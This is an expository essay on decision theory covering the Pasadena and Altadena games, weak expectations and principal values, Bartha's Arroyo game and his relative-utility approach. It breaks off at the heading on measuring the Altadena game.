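# Bartha's "Making Do Without Expectations" and the Pasadena Game

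## The Pasadena game and why it has no expected value

The Pasadena game is a gamble on tosses of a fair coin. Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced it in *Vexing Expectations* (2004) as a puzzle for decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. Every outcome has a known probability and a known, finite payoff, but the average that decision theorists would normally compute from these numbers does not exist. Without it, they have no standard way to say what the game is worth. Paul Bartha's *Making Do Without Expectations* (2016) offers a way to compare such gambles without this average.

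### Utility, gambles and expectation

Decision theorists use a number, called utility, to measure how good an outcome is for an agent. A gamble is an option that yields various outcomes with given probabilities. To value a gamble, they multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add the results. The total is the gamble's expectation.

Suppose a coin toss gives an agent 10 units of utility on heads and takes away 4 on tails. The expectation is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−4) = 3, so an agent who maximizes expected utility prefers this gamble to a sure 2 units and prefers a sure 5 units to the gamble. It makes no difference whether the agent adds the heads term or the tails term first. With infinitely many outcomes, the order can change the total, so a gamble has an expectation only if every order of adding gives the same total.

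### The game and its series

In the Pasadena game, a player tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the payoff is (−1)ⁿ⁻¹ · 2ⁿ/n units of utility. The player therefore wins when n is odd and loses when n is even, and the size of the payoff grows without limit as n increases.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
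| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32/5 | 1/5 |

The probability of a first heads on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, which cancels the 2ⁿ in the payoff and leaves 1/n with alternating sign. The weighted payoffs are thus the terms of the series

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

In the order of the tosses, the running totals are 1, 0.5, 0.83, 0.58, 0.78 and so on, and they close in on ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. It is tempting to stop there and price the game at 0.69. But Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision Theory without Finite Standard Expected Value*, add the very same terms with two positive ones for each negative one:

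(1 + 1/3 − 1/2) + (1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4) + (1/9 + 1/11 − 1/6) + … = 1.5 ln 2, or about 1.04.

A short calculation confirms the figure. Halving every term of the original series and putting a zero before each gives 0 + 1/2 + 0 − 1/4 + 0 + 1/6 + 0 − 1/8 + …, which sums to 0.5 ln 2. When this is added to the original series term by term, the halves and sixths cancel, the two quarters combine into −1/2, the two eighths combine into −1/4, and so on. The result is 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …, so it sums to ln 2 + 0.5 ln 2. With one positive term for every two negative ones, the total is instead 0.5 ln 2, about 0.35, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes.

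### Why any total is possible

A conditionally convergent series is an infinite sum that has a finite total in one order and different totals in other orders. The Pasadena series is a standard example. By the Riemann rearrangement theorem, the terms of any such series can be reordered to add up to any chosen number.

Reordering the terms can give any total because the sum of the positive terms alone, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, grows past every bound, the sum of the negative terms does the same in the other direction, and the individual terms shrink towards zero. To get a total of 1.5, one can add positive terms until the sum passes 1.5, then negative terms until it falls below, and repeat. The first three positive terms bring the sum to about 1.53, and −1/2 brings it down to 1.03. The next five positive terms, 1/7 to 1/15, lift it to 1.52, and −1/4 lowers it to 1.27. There are infinitely many terms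 of each sign, so the process can go on for ever and use every term. Each overshoot is no larger than the last term added, and since those terms shrink, the sums converge to 1.5. To get a total of positive infinity, one can add positive terms until the sum passes 1, then one negative term, then positive terms until the sum passes 2, then another negative term, and so on.

Someone could reply that the tosses happen in a definite order and that this order deserves priority. Nover and Hájek answer by imagining that the organisers write the payoff for each outcome on its own card, drop the stack, and pick it up in a different order. The cards specify the game completely, and each outcome still has the same payoff, so the game is the same even though the terms would now be read off in a different order.

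The game can also be played without coin tosses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the St Petersburg game in which a single dart, thrown at the line between 0 and 1, selects the outcome. Half of the line stands for a first heads on toss 1, a quarter for a first heads on toss 2, and so on. The same method would work for the Pasadena game. There would then be no sequence of events, and the intervals could be arranged along the line in any order.

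In *Putting Expectations in Order*, Alan Baker (2007) disputes Nover and Hájek's complaint that decision theory "goes silent" about the game. He replies that the theory gives several conflicting verdicts, and that it should be sensitive to order. A difficulty for this position is that fixing the order does not always produce a value. Baker's own example, the Alternating St Petersburg game, has no standard value even under restrictions on the order of adding.

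Jan Sprenger and Remco Heesen (2011), in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, avoid the problem by putting a ceiling on utility. They treat the payoffs as money and assume that no amount of money can bring more than some maximum utility, so every gamble has an expectation. They acknowledge that the value of a single Pasadena game then depends on each player's utility function. Their approach also values a different game from the one in the table above, which the ceiling excludes because its payoffs are already amounts of utility.

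### Undefined and infinite expectations

The older St Petersburg game, which goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1713, uses the same coin but pays 2ⁿ units if the first heads comes on toss n. Each payoff multiplied by its probability is 1, so the expectation is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite but still defined. Many people find this absurd, because it implies that a player should give up any finite amount for one turn at a game that pays 4 or less three times out of four.

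Vallentyne and Lauwers's general rule is to add the positive and negative weighted payoffs separately. If both totals are finite, their sum is the expectation. If only one is infinite, the expectation is infinite in that direction, whatever order the payoffs are added in. If both are infinite, there is no expectation. The St Petersburg game has no negative payoffs and its positive total is infinite, so its expectation is infinite. The Pasadena game has payoffs of both signs and both totals are infinite, so it has no expectation.

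There is also a separate argument for giving the St Petersburg game an infinite expectation, and it doesn't work for the Pasadena game. Suppose the organisers call off the St Petersburg game, paying nothing, if no heads has appeared by toss 10. This shortened game has an expectation of 10, and the full game always pays at least as much and sometimes more. A cut-off at toss 1,000 gives an expectation of 1,000, and the cut-off can be set at any later toss, so the full game must be worth more than any finite amount. A shortened Pasadena game doesn't set a minimum value for the full game in this way, because the outcomes it leaves out include enormous losses as well as enormous gains.

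A gamble that gives even a small probability of playing the Pasadena game, and otherwise an ordinary prize, also has no expectation. The positive and negative parts of the game's sum are both infinite, and multiplying them by a small probability leaves them infinite. Hayden Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, concludes that an agent who goes by expectations alone cannot rank the game against any option, including a second copy of the game, since two undefined quantities are not equal.

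### The Altadena game and dominance

This matters more because some comparisons with the Pasadena game are easy. Nover and Hájek also invented the Altadena game, which uses the same coin and pays one unit more in every state (each way the tosses can turn out).

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Pasadena | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 | 32/5 |
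| Altadena | 3 | −1 | 11/3 | −3 | 37/5 |

Nobody who understands the table would choose Pasadena over Altadena, but the Altadena game has no expectation either. Its terms add up to about 1.69 in toss order, one more than Pasadena's 0.69, but they can add up to any other number if reordered. Using toss order for Altadena and a more favorable order for Pasadena can make Pasadena look better by any margin. *Flummoxing Expectations* (Wilkinson 2024) uses this pair as a leading example of a case where expected utility theory gives no ranking, although the right one seems obvious.

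This is obvious because one option statewise dominates the other, meaning that it does at least as well in every state and better in some. The St Petersburg game also statewise dominates the Pasadena game. The two pay the same if the first toss lands heads, and St Petersburg pays more in every other state.

Statewise dominance requires both options to depend on the same states. If the two games used separate coins, Altadena could yield −3 while Pasadena yielded 32/5. Stochastic dominance covers this case. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of utility, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a higher chance. Altadena stochastically dominates Pasadena whether the games share a coin or use separate ones. For instance, the chance of reaching at least 3 is 2/3 in the Altadena game and 1/24 in the Pasadena game.

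Mark Colyvan (2006), in *No Expectations*, argues that dominance reasoning largely overcomes the limitation that the Pasadena game exposes. It does settle the choice between Pasadena and Altadena, but its scope is limited. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), which defends stochastic dominance as a general theory of choice, discusses the case of the Pasadena game against a sure 100. The game pays at least 100 only about once in 1,500 plays, but it has some chance of paying at least 1,000. Neither option dominates the other, so on that theory either choice is permissible.

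No gamble with a finite expectation dominates the Pasadena game or is dominated by it. To dominate the game, a gamble would need gains whose probability-weighted sum is at least as large as Pasadena's, which is infinite. To be dominated by it, a gamble would need losses whose probability-weighted sum is at least as large as Pasadena's, which is also infinite. In either case the gamble would not have a finite expectation. Dominance therefore cannot place the game's value between those of two ordinary gambles, however far apart they are.

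A small change to the payoffs can also remove dominance. The Altadena game pays one unit more than the Pasadena game for every outcome. If it instead paid one unit less when the first heads came on toss 100, which has a chance of less than one in 10³⁰, it would still look clearly better than Pasadena, but neither kind of dominance would hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with variants of the St Petersburg game.

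### Fine's result

The axioms on which expected utility theory usually rests, which are conditions on an agent's preferences, also fail to fix a value where the sum does not. Terrence Fine (2008) showed in *Evaluating the Pasadena, Altadena, and St Petersburg Gambles* that an agent can give the three games any finite values and remain consistent with the standard axioms and with the usual ranking of gambles that have finite expectations.

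Suppose, for example, that an agent values the Pasadena game at 50. The axioms then require the agent to value a 50-50 mixture of the Pasadena game and a sure 10 at 30, halfway between 50 and 10. But the axioms don't relate the 50 itself to the payoffs in the table, because no mixture of gambles with finite expectations amounts to the Pasadena game. The agent could equally well value the game at −50 and the mixture at −20.

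Fine's result means that the game does not make the standard theory inconsistent, which one could take as good news. But it also lets an agent value Pasadena above both Altadena and St Petersburg, against intuition and against dominance. Hájek and Nover (2008), in *Complex Expectations*, call this a reductio of the standard theory and ask for new axioms. Their view is the more convincing one on the choice between Pasadena and Altadena, because a set of axioms is missing something if it lets an agent pay to swap Altadena for Pasadena, and so lose a unit in every state on top of the fee.

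It is harder to say which axioms to add. Hájek and Nover had already suggested in *Perplexing Expectations* (2006) that further preference axioms might make the value of the Pasadena game determinate. An axiom of statewise dominance would rule out the perverse ranking, but it would not supply a value. It rules out valuing Pasadena at 5 and Altadena at 3, but allows values of 12 and 13, or −1,000 and −999.

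### A missing value and a missing ranking

The Pasadena game exposes what Bartha calls a value gap, which occurs when decision theory assigns no value to a gamble. Bartha takes up the two separate tasks that this gap creates.

One response is to assign the game a value anyway. The main candidate is the weak expectation, which Kenny Easwaran proposed in *Strong and Weak Expectations* (2008). A gamble's weak expectation is the number that its average payoff is almost certain to be near after enough plays. The Pasadena game has a weak expectation, but Bartha proves that some similar gambles do not.

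The other task is to rank a gamble against another option without assigning the gamble a value. For this, Bartha offers relative utilities, which measure options against one another instead of one at a time. If both options had finite values, those values would also rank them. Knowing that Altadena is better than Pasadena by one unit, however, does not determine the value of either game. But a player who holds a ticket for one game and can exchange it for the other needs only the ranking.

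## Testing whether a gamble has a weak expectation

Easwaran's proposal for valuing the Pasadena game starts from repeated play. If someone takes a bet ten thousand times, winning 10 on heads and losing 4 on tails, the average payoff will almost certainly be close to 3, the bet's expectation. In *Strong and weak expectations*, Easwaran suggests that a gamble's long-run payout constrains the value of a single play. The Pasadena game has no expectation, but if its average payoff over many plays still tends to lie near some number, that number is a candidate for the game's value.

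### Two kinds of convergence

The running average of a gamble's payoffs converges to a number with probability 1 if, with probability 1, it closes in on that number and stays close over an endless run of plays. It converges to the number in probability if, for any margin of error, the chance that the average after k plays is within that margin of the number approaches 1 as k grows. Convergence in probability concerns runs of each fixed length rather than the whole of an endless run.

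A gamble's strong expectation is the number that its average payoff over repeated plays approaches with probability 1, and its weak expectation is the number that this average approaches in probability. Vallentyne and Lauwers explain that a gamble has a finite strong expectation exactly when it has a finite ordinary expectation. The weak expectation then has the same value.

The Pasadena game has a weak expectation of ln 2 but no strong one. Sprenger and Heesen report Easwaran's proof that, with probability 1, the average payoff in an endless run takes both arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values. Yet after a large number of plays fixed in advance, the average is very probably close to ln 2. These facts are compatible because big swings become rarer but never stop. The chance that play k has a payoff larger than k in size, enough to move the average by about 1 unit or more, shrinks roughly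 like 1/(k log₂ k). This chance is tiny for any particular late play, but the sum of these chances over an endless run is infinite.

It therefore matters who decides when to stop. Easwaran, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that a player who can quit at any time can almost certainly make as much profit as she likes, whatever the price per play, by waiting for a large enough win and then leaving. Likewise, an organiser who can end the run at any time can almost certainly profit at the player's expense. The weak expectation applies to runs whose length nobody can change. In a long enough run of this kind, a player will very probably end up behind if she pays 0.8 per play and ahead if she pays 0.6.

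### The tail condition and the truncation condition

There is a test for a weak expectation that needs only the payoffs and their probabilities. Vallentyne and Lauwers take it from textbooks by William Feller and Rick Durrett. A gamble has a finite weak expectation v if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Tail condition: x multiplied by the probability of a payoff larger than x in size tends to zero as x grows.
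- Truncation condition: if one replaces every payoff larger than x in size with zero, the expectation of the resulting gamble tends to v as x grows.

The product in the tail condition is the expected number of payoffs larger than x in x plays. Each such payoff contributes more than 1 unit to the average of those plays. The condition therefore ensures that a single extreme payoff rarely dominates the average of a long run.

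In the Pasadena game, a first heads on toss n brings a payoff of size 2ⁿ/n. For n ≥ 2, the payoff is larger than this exactly when the first heads comes later, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. At x = 2ⁿ/n, the product is therefore 2ⁿ/n × 1/2ⁿ = 1/n. For n = 10, x is 102.4, the probability is 1/1,024 and the product is 0.1. As x rises from one payoff size to the next, the product climbs to just under 2/(n + 1). Both 1/n and 2/(n + 1) tend to zero, so the game meets the tail condition.

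The payoffs never get smaller in size as the toss number rises, so truncating the game at 2ⁿ/n keeps only the first n terms of the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − … The truncated expectation is about 0.646 for n = 10 and 0.669 for n = 20. It converges to ln 2, or about 0.693, and the game passes the test.

Vallentyne and Lauwers point out that the test in effect adds the terms in order of payoff size. This gives a reply to Nover and Hájek's example of the dropped cards, because reshuffling the cards does not change which payoffs are larger or what the average of many plays will probably be.

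Weak expectations can also be used to compare several options that have no expectation. The Altadena game has a weak expectation of 1 + ln 2, so it ranks one unit above the Pasadena game. An otherwise ordinary gamble that includes a small chance of playing the Pasadena game has no expectation, but it does have a weak expectation. For example, an option that gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of playing the game and otherwise a sure 10 has a weak expectation of about 9.9907.

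However, a small change to the payoffs can make the weak expectation infinite. Vallentyne and Lauwers consider a version of the Pasadena game with every win increased by 1% and every loss unchanged. The truncated expectations then grow without limit, because 1% of an infinite sum is still infinite, so the weak expectation rises from ln 2 (about 0.69) to infinity.

### Bartha's Arroyo game

To prove that some gambles have no weak expectation, Bartha uses the Arroyo game, which pays (−1)ⁿ⁺¹ · (n + 1) with probability 1/(n(n + 1)). One could play it by throwing a dart at the line between 0 and 1, where outcome n occurs if the dart lands between 1/(n + 1) and 1/n.

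| Outcome n | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/6 | −3 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 4 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/20 | −5 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/30 | 6 | 1/5 |

The last column is the Pasadena series again. The payoffs also grow in size from one outcome to the next, so the truncated expectations tend to ln 2 and the game meets the truncation condition.

The gamble fails the tail condition. Its payoff is larger than N + 1 in size only if the dart lands below 1/(N + 1), which has a probability of 1/(N + 1). The product is therefore always 1 at x = N + 1. At x = 10, for example, it is 10 × 1/10 = 1.

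| Game | x | Probability of a payoff larger than x in size | Product | Truncated expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasadena | 102.4 | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 0.646 |
| Pasadena | 52,428.8 | 1/1,048,576 | 0.05 | 0.669 |
| Arroyo | 10 | 1/10 | 1 | 0.746 |
| Arroyo | 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1 | 0.694 |

The failure affects repeated play. In 1,000 plays of the Arroyo game, the chance of at least one payoff larger than 1,000 in absolute value is about 63%. In a million plays, the chance of at least one larger than a million is still about 63%. For the Pasadena game, the corresponding chances are about 11% and 6%. As the number of plays grows, the chance that the average Arroyo payoff is within 1 of ln 2 approaches about 36%, whereas a weak expectation of ln 2 would require it to approach 100%.

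The Pasadena game still passes the test, so this result does not refute Easwaran's valuation of it. Easwaran had also acknowledged from the start that some games have neither kind of expectation. A simple example is Vallentyne and Lauwers's Symmetric St Petersburg game, in which the player wins or loses 4 with probability 1/4 each, wins or loses 8 with probability 1/8 each, and so on. The weighted payoffs of that game are all 1 or −1, so they have no total even when added in order of size. The Arroyo game is more like the Pasadena game, since it has exactly the same weighted payoffs. It shows that whether a game has a weak expectation depends on how its probabilities and payoffs are paired, and cannot be determined from the series of weighted payoffs alone.

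The result undermines the hope that weak expectations would remove the value gap. If the organisers add one unit to every payoff of the Arroyo game, the new game is obviously better, but neither version has a weak expectation by which to rank them. Even an option that gives only a 1 in 1,000 chance of playing the Arroyo game, and otherwise a sure 10, has no weak expectation, because the product in the tail condition tends to 0.001 instead of zero.

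Vallentyne and Lauwers also assign some gambles a range of values, based on the range in which the long-run average is almost certain to lie. They describe a game whose payoffs are the same sizes as Pasadena's, but with signs chosen so that the truncated expectations keep moving between 0 and 1. It meets the tail condition but fails the truncation condition, and they value it at between 0 and 1. This method doesn't help with the Arroyo game, whose range runs from minus infinity to infinity because the chance that its average lies beyond any given number does not shrink to zero.

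### Weak expectations and a single play

A weak expectation describes long runs of play, but an agent may be offered only one play. Easwaran argues that if repeated players would very probably lose money overall at a given price, that price is also too high for one play. Sprenger and Heesen note that neither Easwaran nor Hájek and Nover, who discussed the proposal in the same year, reached a final verdict on it. Among its supporters, Vallentyne finds it compelling in general, while Lauwers accepts it as compelling only for single-stage gambles.

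Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation may be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. He concludes that agents should not rely on the weak expectation without further information.

A gamble's long-run average can differ greatly from what a single play is likely to pay. Suppose the organisers add a bonus of 100 × 2¹⁰⁰ to the Pasadena game if the first heads comes on toss 100. The weak expectation rises by 100, although someone who plays once has less than one chance in 10³⁰ of getting the bonus. A defender of weak expectations can reply that ordinary expectations behave in the same way, since a bet offering only this bonus has an expectation of 100.

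This reply only partly succeeds. For a bet with finitely many outcomes, the standard axioms fix the value of a single play without appeal to the long run. Fine's result shows that they don't fix a value for the Pasadena game, so the case for any particular value rests entirely on the long-run argument. That argument also requires extremely long runs, since the chance that some payoff in the Pasadena game exceeds the number of plays does not fall below 1% until there are more than 10²⁸ plays.

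Sprenger and Heesen object to basing a price on what will very probably happen. The average of a long run is close to ln 2 except in a set of cases with a tiny probability, so using ln 2 as the price means neglecting those cases. But if agents may neglect improbable cases, they could neglect only the worst ones. The averaged game would then have limited losses and unlimited gains, so its expectation would be infinite. Neglecting only the best cases would make its expectation minus infinity.

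Sprenger and Heesen consider the reply that the convergence holds for every sufficiently long run, not just for one chosen length. They answer that the same problem arises at every length, because the average of any fixed number of Pasadena games still has no expectation. A second reply is that agents should neglect large gains and large losses evenly. Sprenger and Heesen think this begs the question, since it assumes a privileged way of neglecting outcomes, much as adding in toss order assumes a privileged order.

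The case for treating improbable gains and losses alike is stronger than they allow. An agent who neglected only improbable losses would place infinite value on both the Pasadena game and the reversed game, in which wins and losses are swapped. The agent would therefore pay any price to take either side of the same bet. *Symmetries of Value* (Goodsell 2025) starts from the principles that reversing all outcomes should reverse the ranking of gambles, and that shifting or stretching all outcomes should leave the ranking unchanged. Together with standard axioms and stochastic dominance, these principles give the Pasadena game a value of ln 2 without appealing to repeated play.

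Sprenger and Heesen's own alternative relies on bounded utility. They consider an averaged game, which pays a player the average payoff of many plays. They prove that if agents' utility has a ceiling and a floor and rises continuously with money, their prices for this game will all approach the weak expectation as the number of plays grows. The proof works because the bounds limit how much improbable cases can change an expected utility. If utilities lie between −1 and 1, cases with a total probability of 0.001 can change it by at most 0.002.

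The same agents may still disagree about one play of the Pasadena game, so Sprenger and Heesen conclude that ln 2 is the rational price in the long run but not for a single play. Their theorem explains why ln 2 seems attractive, but only for agents with bounded utility. If utility is unbounded, outcomes with a probability of 0.001 can outweigh all the others.

### Principal values

Easwaran later proposed a broader measure, the principal value, in *Principal Values and Weak Expectations* (2014). A gamble's principal value is the limit of its truncated expectations. The Pasadena and Arroyo games both have a principal value of ln 2, because both meet the truncation condition.

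Principal values need a safeguard, because adding the same amount to every payoff can destroy them. In the Symmetric St Petersburg game, gains and losses of each size cancel, so every truncated expectation is 0. If one unit is added to every payoff, truncating at 1,024 includes the loss of 1,023 but not the matching gain of 1,025, and the expectation is about 0. Truncating at 1,025 includes both, and the expectation is about 1. The same jump occurs at every higher power of 2, so the truncated expectations never settle and the new game has no principal value.

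Easwaran regards this kind of sensitivity as unacceptable. In a passage Goodsell quotes, he argues that because utility has no natural zero or unit, adding a constant to every payoff should add the same constant to the gamble's value, and multiplying every payoff by a positive constant should multiply the value by that constant. Goodsell agrees with the constraint but notes that it doesn't follow from the lack of a natural zero alone. Describing the same outcomes with different numbers is like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, whereas making every outcome one unit better produces a different gamble. Deriving the constraint also requires assuming that only the probabilities and the relative spacing of the outcomes matter.

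Easwaran therefore uses a principal value only if the gamble has stable tails, a term from Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory*. Let T(x) be the product from the tail condition, x multiplied by the probability of a payoff whose absolute value exceeds x. A gamble has stable tails if, for some positive number ε, the difference T(x − ε) − T(x + ε) tends to zero as x grows. If a gamble has stable tails, adding a constant to every payoff changes its principal value by that constant.

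Every gamble that meets the tail condition has stable tails, because T(x) tends to zero. Principal values therefore agree with weak expectations wherever finite weak expectations exist. A gamble can also have stable tails if T(x) tends to some other number, as long as T(x) does not keep jumping. In the Symmetric St Petersburg game, T(x) drops from about 4 to 2 at every power of 2, so the tails are not stable.

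Meacham reports that the 2014 proposal handles the Arroyo game, and a calculation confirms this. With ε = 1/2 and x = 10, T(9.5) = 9.5 × 1/9 ≈ 1.056 and T(10.5) = 10.5 × 1/10 = 1.05. The difference is about 0.006, and at x = 1,000 it is less than one millionth. T(x) tends to 1, so the difference tends to zero and the tails are stable. The Arroyo game has a stable principal value of ln 2, and the version that pays one unit more has a value of 1 + ln 2.

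The original reason for using weak expectations does not support this extension. A player who pays 2 per play will almost certainly end up behind after a long run of Pasadena games, but in the Arroyo game the same player still has about a 28% chance of ending up ahead, however long the run. Long-run results therefore don't single out ln 2 as the Arroyo game's price, as they would have to for Easwaran's 2008 argument to apply. Meacham still finds principal values plausible, but notes that it is hard to give a principled argument for them and that Easwaran remains agnostic for that reason.

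## Setting up a comparison with relative utilities

Weak expectations and principal values assign a number to each game separately. A relative utility instead measures one option against a second, with a third as the zero point. Bartha (2007) developed the idea in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* for Pascal's Wager, in which one outcome seems infinitely good. The later work on the Pasadena game builds on this theory.

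### A ratio of utility differences

The relative utility U(A, B; Z) measures option A against option B from base-point Z, which must be no better than A or B. If all three options have ordinary utilities, written u(A), u(B) and u(Z), then

U(A, B; Z) = [u(A) − u(Z)] / [u(B) − u(Z)].

Suppose Z, A and B have utilities of 2, 5 and 8. Moving from Z to A gains 3 units and moving from Z to B gains 6, so U(A, B; Z) = 3/6 = 1/2. This means A's utility is halfway between those of Z and B.

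This ratio does not depend on the scale. The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so we can multiply every utility by 10 and add 7. The three utilities become 27, 57 and 87, and the ratio is (57 − 27)/(87 − 27) = 30/60, which is still 1/2. Subtracting removes the added 7, and dividing removes the factor of 10. The simpler ratio u(A)/u(B) changes from 0.625 to about 0.655.

The ratio depends on the base-point. If Z had a utility of 4 on the original scale, U(A, B; Z) would be 1/4. But A's ratio would still be less than B's, which is always 1. For options with ordinary finite utilities, moving the base-point never changes the ranking. Bartha notes that relative utilities contain the same information as ordinary ones in such cases.

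### Defining the ratio from preferences

The formula cannot be used if the options have no utilities to subtract. Bartha therefore defines relative utility in terms of an agent's preferences between gambles. Suppose the agent ranks A between Z and B, and compares A with a gamble that gives B with probability α and Z otherwise. The relative utility U(A, B; Z) is the α at which the gamble and A are equally good.

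With utilities of 2, 5 and 8, the mixture has an expectation of 8α + 2(1 − α), or 2 + 6α. This equals 5 when α is 1/2, so the definition agrees with the formula.

Sometimes no mixture matches A exactly. In that case, α is the chance of B at which the agent's preference switches. She prefers A to every mixture with a lower chance of B, and prefers every mixture with a higher chance of B to A.

If A is better than B, we find the threshold for B between Z and A and take its reciprocal. In the example, U(B, A; Z) = 1/(1/2) = 2. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, the relative utility is 1.

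A relative utility can also be infinite. Suppose an agent would give up B for any chance of A, however small, even if she gets Z when the gamble fails. The threshold for B between Z and A is then 0, so U(B, A; Z) = 0, and its inverse U(A, B; Z) is infinite. This defines infinite value using only preferences between gambles, without requiring any outcome to have an infinite utility of its own.

### Axioms and linearity

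Expected utility theory usually rests on axioms like these:

- Ordering: the agent can rank any two options, and her rankings are transitive (if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A).
- Better prizes: replacing a prize in a gamble with a better one improves the gamble.
- Better chances: raising the probability of the better of two prizes improves the gamble.
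- Compound gambles: if the prizes of a gamble are themselves gambles, only the overall probabilities of the final prizes matter.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Bartha keeps the first four axioms and drops continuity, which rules out infinite relative utilities. Continuity requires some mixture of A and Z to be exactly as good as B whenever an agent prefers A to B and B to Z. No such mixture exists if the agent prefers B to Z but also prefers every mixture of A and Z that includes some chance of A over B.

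The other four axioms are enough for Bartha to prove that exactly one relative utility function fits an agent's preferences. He also proves that the function is linear over gambles. For a gamble that gives A with probability p and A′ otherwise,

U(gamble, B; Z) = p · U(A, B; Z) + (1 − p) · U(A′, B; Z).

For example, if A scores 1/2 against B, a gamble that gives B with probability 0.3 and A otherwise scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.65. Relative utilities can therefore be averaged like ordinary utilities, even when some of them are infinite.

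### Maximizing relative to the best outcome

To compare several actions, an agent needs to measure them all against the same option and from the same base-point. Bartha's rule is to maximize expected utility relative to the best outcome. The agent uses the best possible outcome as the option, B, and something no better than any possible outcome as the base-point, Z. Every outcome then has a relative utility between 0 and 1. For each action, she multiplies each outcome's relative utility by its probability and adds the results, then chooses an action with the highest total. If all the outcomes have ordinary finite utilities, this is the same as maximizing expected utility on a scale where Z is 0 and the best outcome is 1.

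Pascal's Wager shows why the rule uses the best outcome. Pascal argued that people should take steps towards believing in God, because any chance of salvation outweighs every worldly sacrifice. If salvation has infinite utility and God exists with positive probability q, wagering for God has an infinite expectation. But so does a mixed strategy, such as tossing a coin to decide whether to wager, because half of an infinite expectation is still infinite. On Bartha's rule, salvation scores 1 and every worldly outcome scores 0. Wagering therefore scores q, and a mixed strategy that leads to wagering with probability p scores pq. If q is 0.01, wagering scores 0.01 and the coin toss 0.005. Measuring against a worldly outcome would bring back the tie, since both would score infinity. Chen and Rubio, in *Surreal Decisions* (2021), also rank wagering above mixed strategies, using John Conway's surreal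 numbers, in which half of an infinite number is smaller than the whole.

Bartha acknowledges that the rule can give two actions the same score even though one is better. For instance, all worldly outcomes score 0 against salvation, although some are better than others. The best action always has the highest score, but it may share that score with worse actions. To break such ties, he suggests removing any dominated actions, raising the base-point to about the level of the worst remaining outcome, and recalculating.

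### Why the Pasadena game strains the 2007 theory

The ordering axiom assumes that an agent can rank the Pasadena game against every other option. Suppose she measures it against a sure 100, with a sure 0 as base-point. To find α, she must compare the game with mixtures of 100 and 0. All these mixtures have finite expectations, so dominance can't rank any of them against the game. If she has no preference between the game and any mixture in some range, there is no threshold, and so no relative utility.

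She could adopt a complete ranking, but the relative utility would then only reflect whichever ranking she chose. Given Fine's result, the axioms let her treat the game as equal to a sure 50, which gives it a relative utility of 1/2, or to a sure 20, which gives it 1/5.

Another difficulty is that the base-point must be no better than any possible outcome. Losses in the Pasadena game have no limit, so no finite outcome is low enough. Bartha allows infinitely bad base-points, and uses damnation as one in a harsher version of the Wager, but such a base-point would make the measure useless for the Pasadena game. An agent would prefer a sure loss of 1,000 to any gamble with some chance of an infinitely bad outcome, even if the gamble otherwise paid 1,000. The threshold would be 1, so losing 1,000 and winning 1,000 would have the same score.

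The rule for choosing the best action also requires a finite number of actions and states, but the Pasadena game has infinitely many states. The game also has no best outcome to measure against, because its gains have no limit. Measuring each payoff against some ordinary sum instead would only shift and rescale the payoffs. For example, with a sure 0 as the zero point and a sure 100 as the unit, the weighted terms would be 1/100, −1/200, 1/300 and so on, and their total would still depend on the order in which they were added. In 2007, Bartha left open whether relative utilities could handle infinitely many states, but thought it worth trying.

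### Comparing whole games

Bartha's 2016 theory extends relative utilities to gambles that have no well-defined value. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the method, the agent compares one game with a mixture of two others. The encyclopedia's example uses the St Petersburg game and two variants. Petrograd pays one unit more than St Petersburg in every state, and Petrograd+ pays two units more. Petrograd is obviously better than St Petersburg, but both have infinite expectations. To measure the difference, the agent considers a mixture that gives Petrograd+ with probability p and St Petersburg otherwise, and asks for which values of p she would prefer the mixture to Petrograd.

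The options in this comparison are whole games instead of individual payoffs, which avoids much of the difficulty. The base-point has to be no better than the games the agent is measuring, but it doesn't have to be worse than every payoff. She needs to rank Petrograd only against mixtures of the other two games. She also doesn't have to add up infinitely many payoffs if she can compare Petrograd with the mixtures another way.

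The choice of base-point can still hide a difference. Suppose the agent measures St Petersburg against Petrograd, with a sure 0 as base-point. She compares St Petersburg with a mixture that gives Petrograd with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise. The 1% chance of nothing takes away 1% of an infinite expectation, and Petrograd's extra unit cannot make up for that, so it is natural to prefer St Petersburg. The same is true of any mixture with some chance of nothing, so the threshold is 1. St Petersburg therefore scores the same as Petrograd, although Petrograd pays more in every state.

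The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it odd that, in Bartha's theory, two options can have equal relative utilities even when one is strictly better, and concludes that relative utilities do not always guide choice. In this example, changing the base-point solves the problem. With St Petersburg as the base-point, missing out on a better game loses only one or two units, so the extra unit in Petrograd makes a difference. Whether the theory succeeds more generally is disputed. Colyvan and Hájek (2016) argue in *Making Ado Without Expectations* that it solves only some of the relevant problems.

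### Measuring the Altadena game

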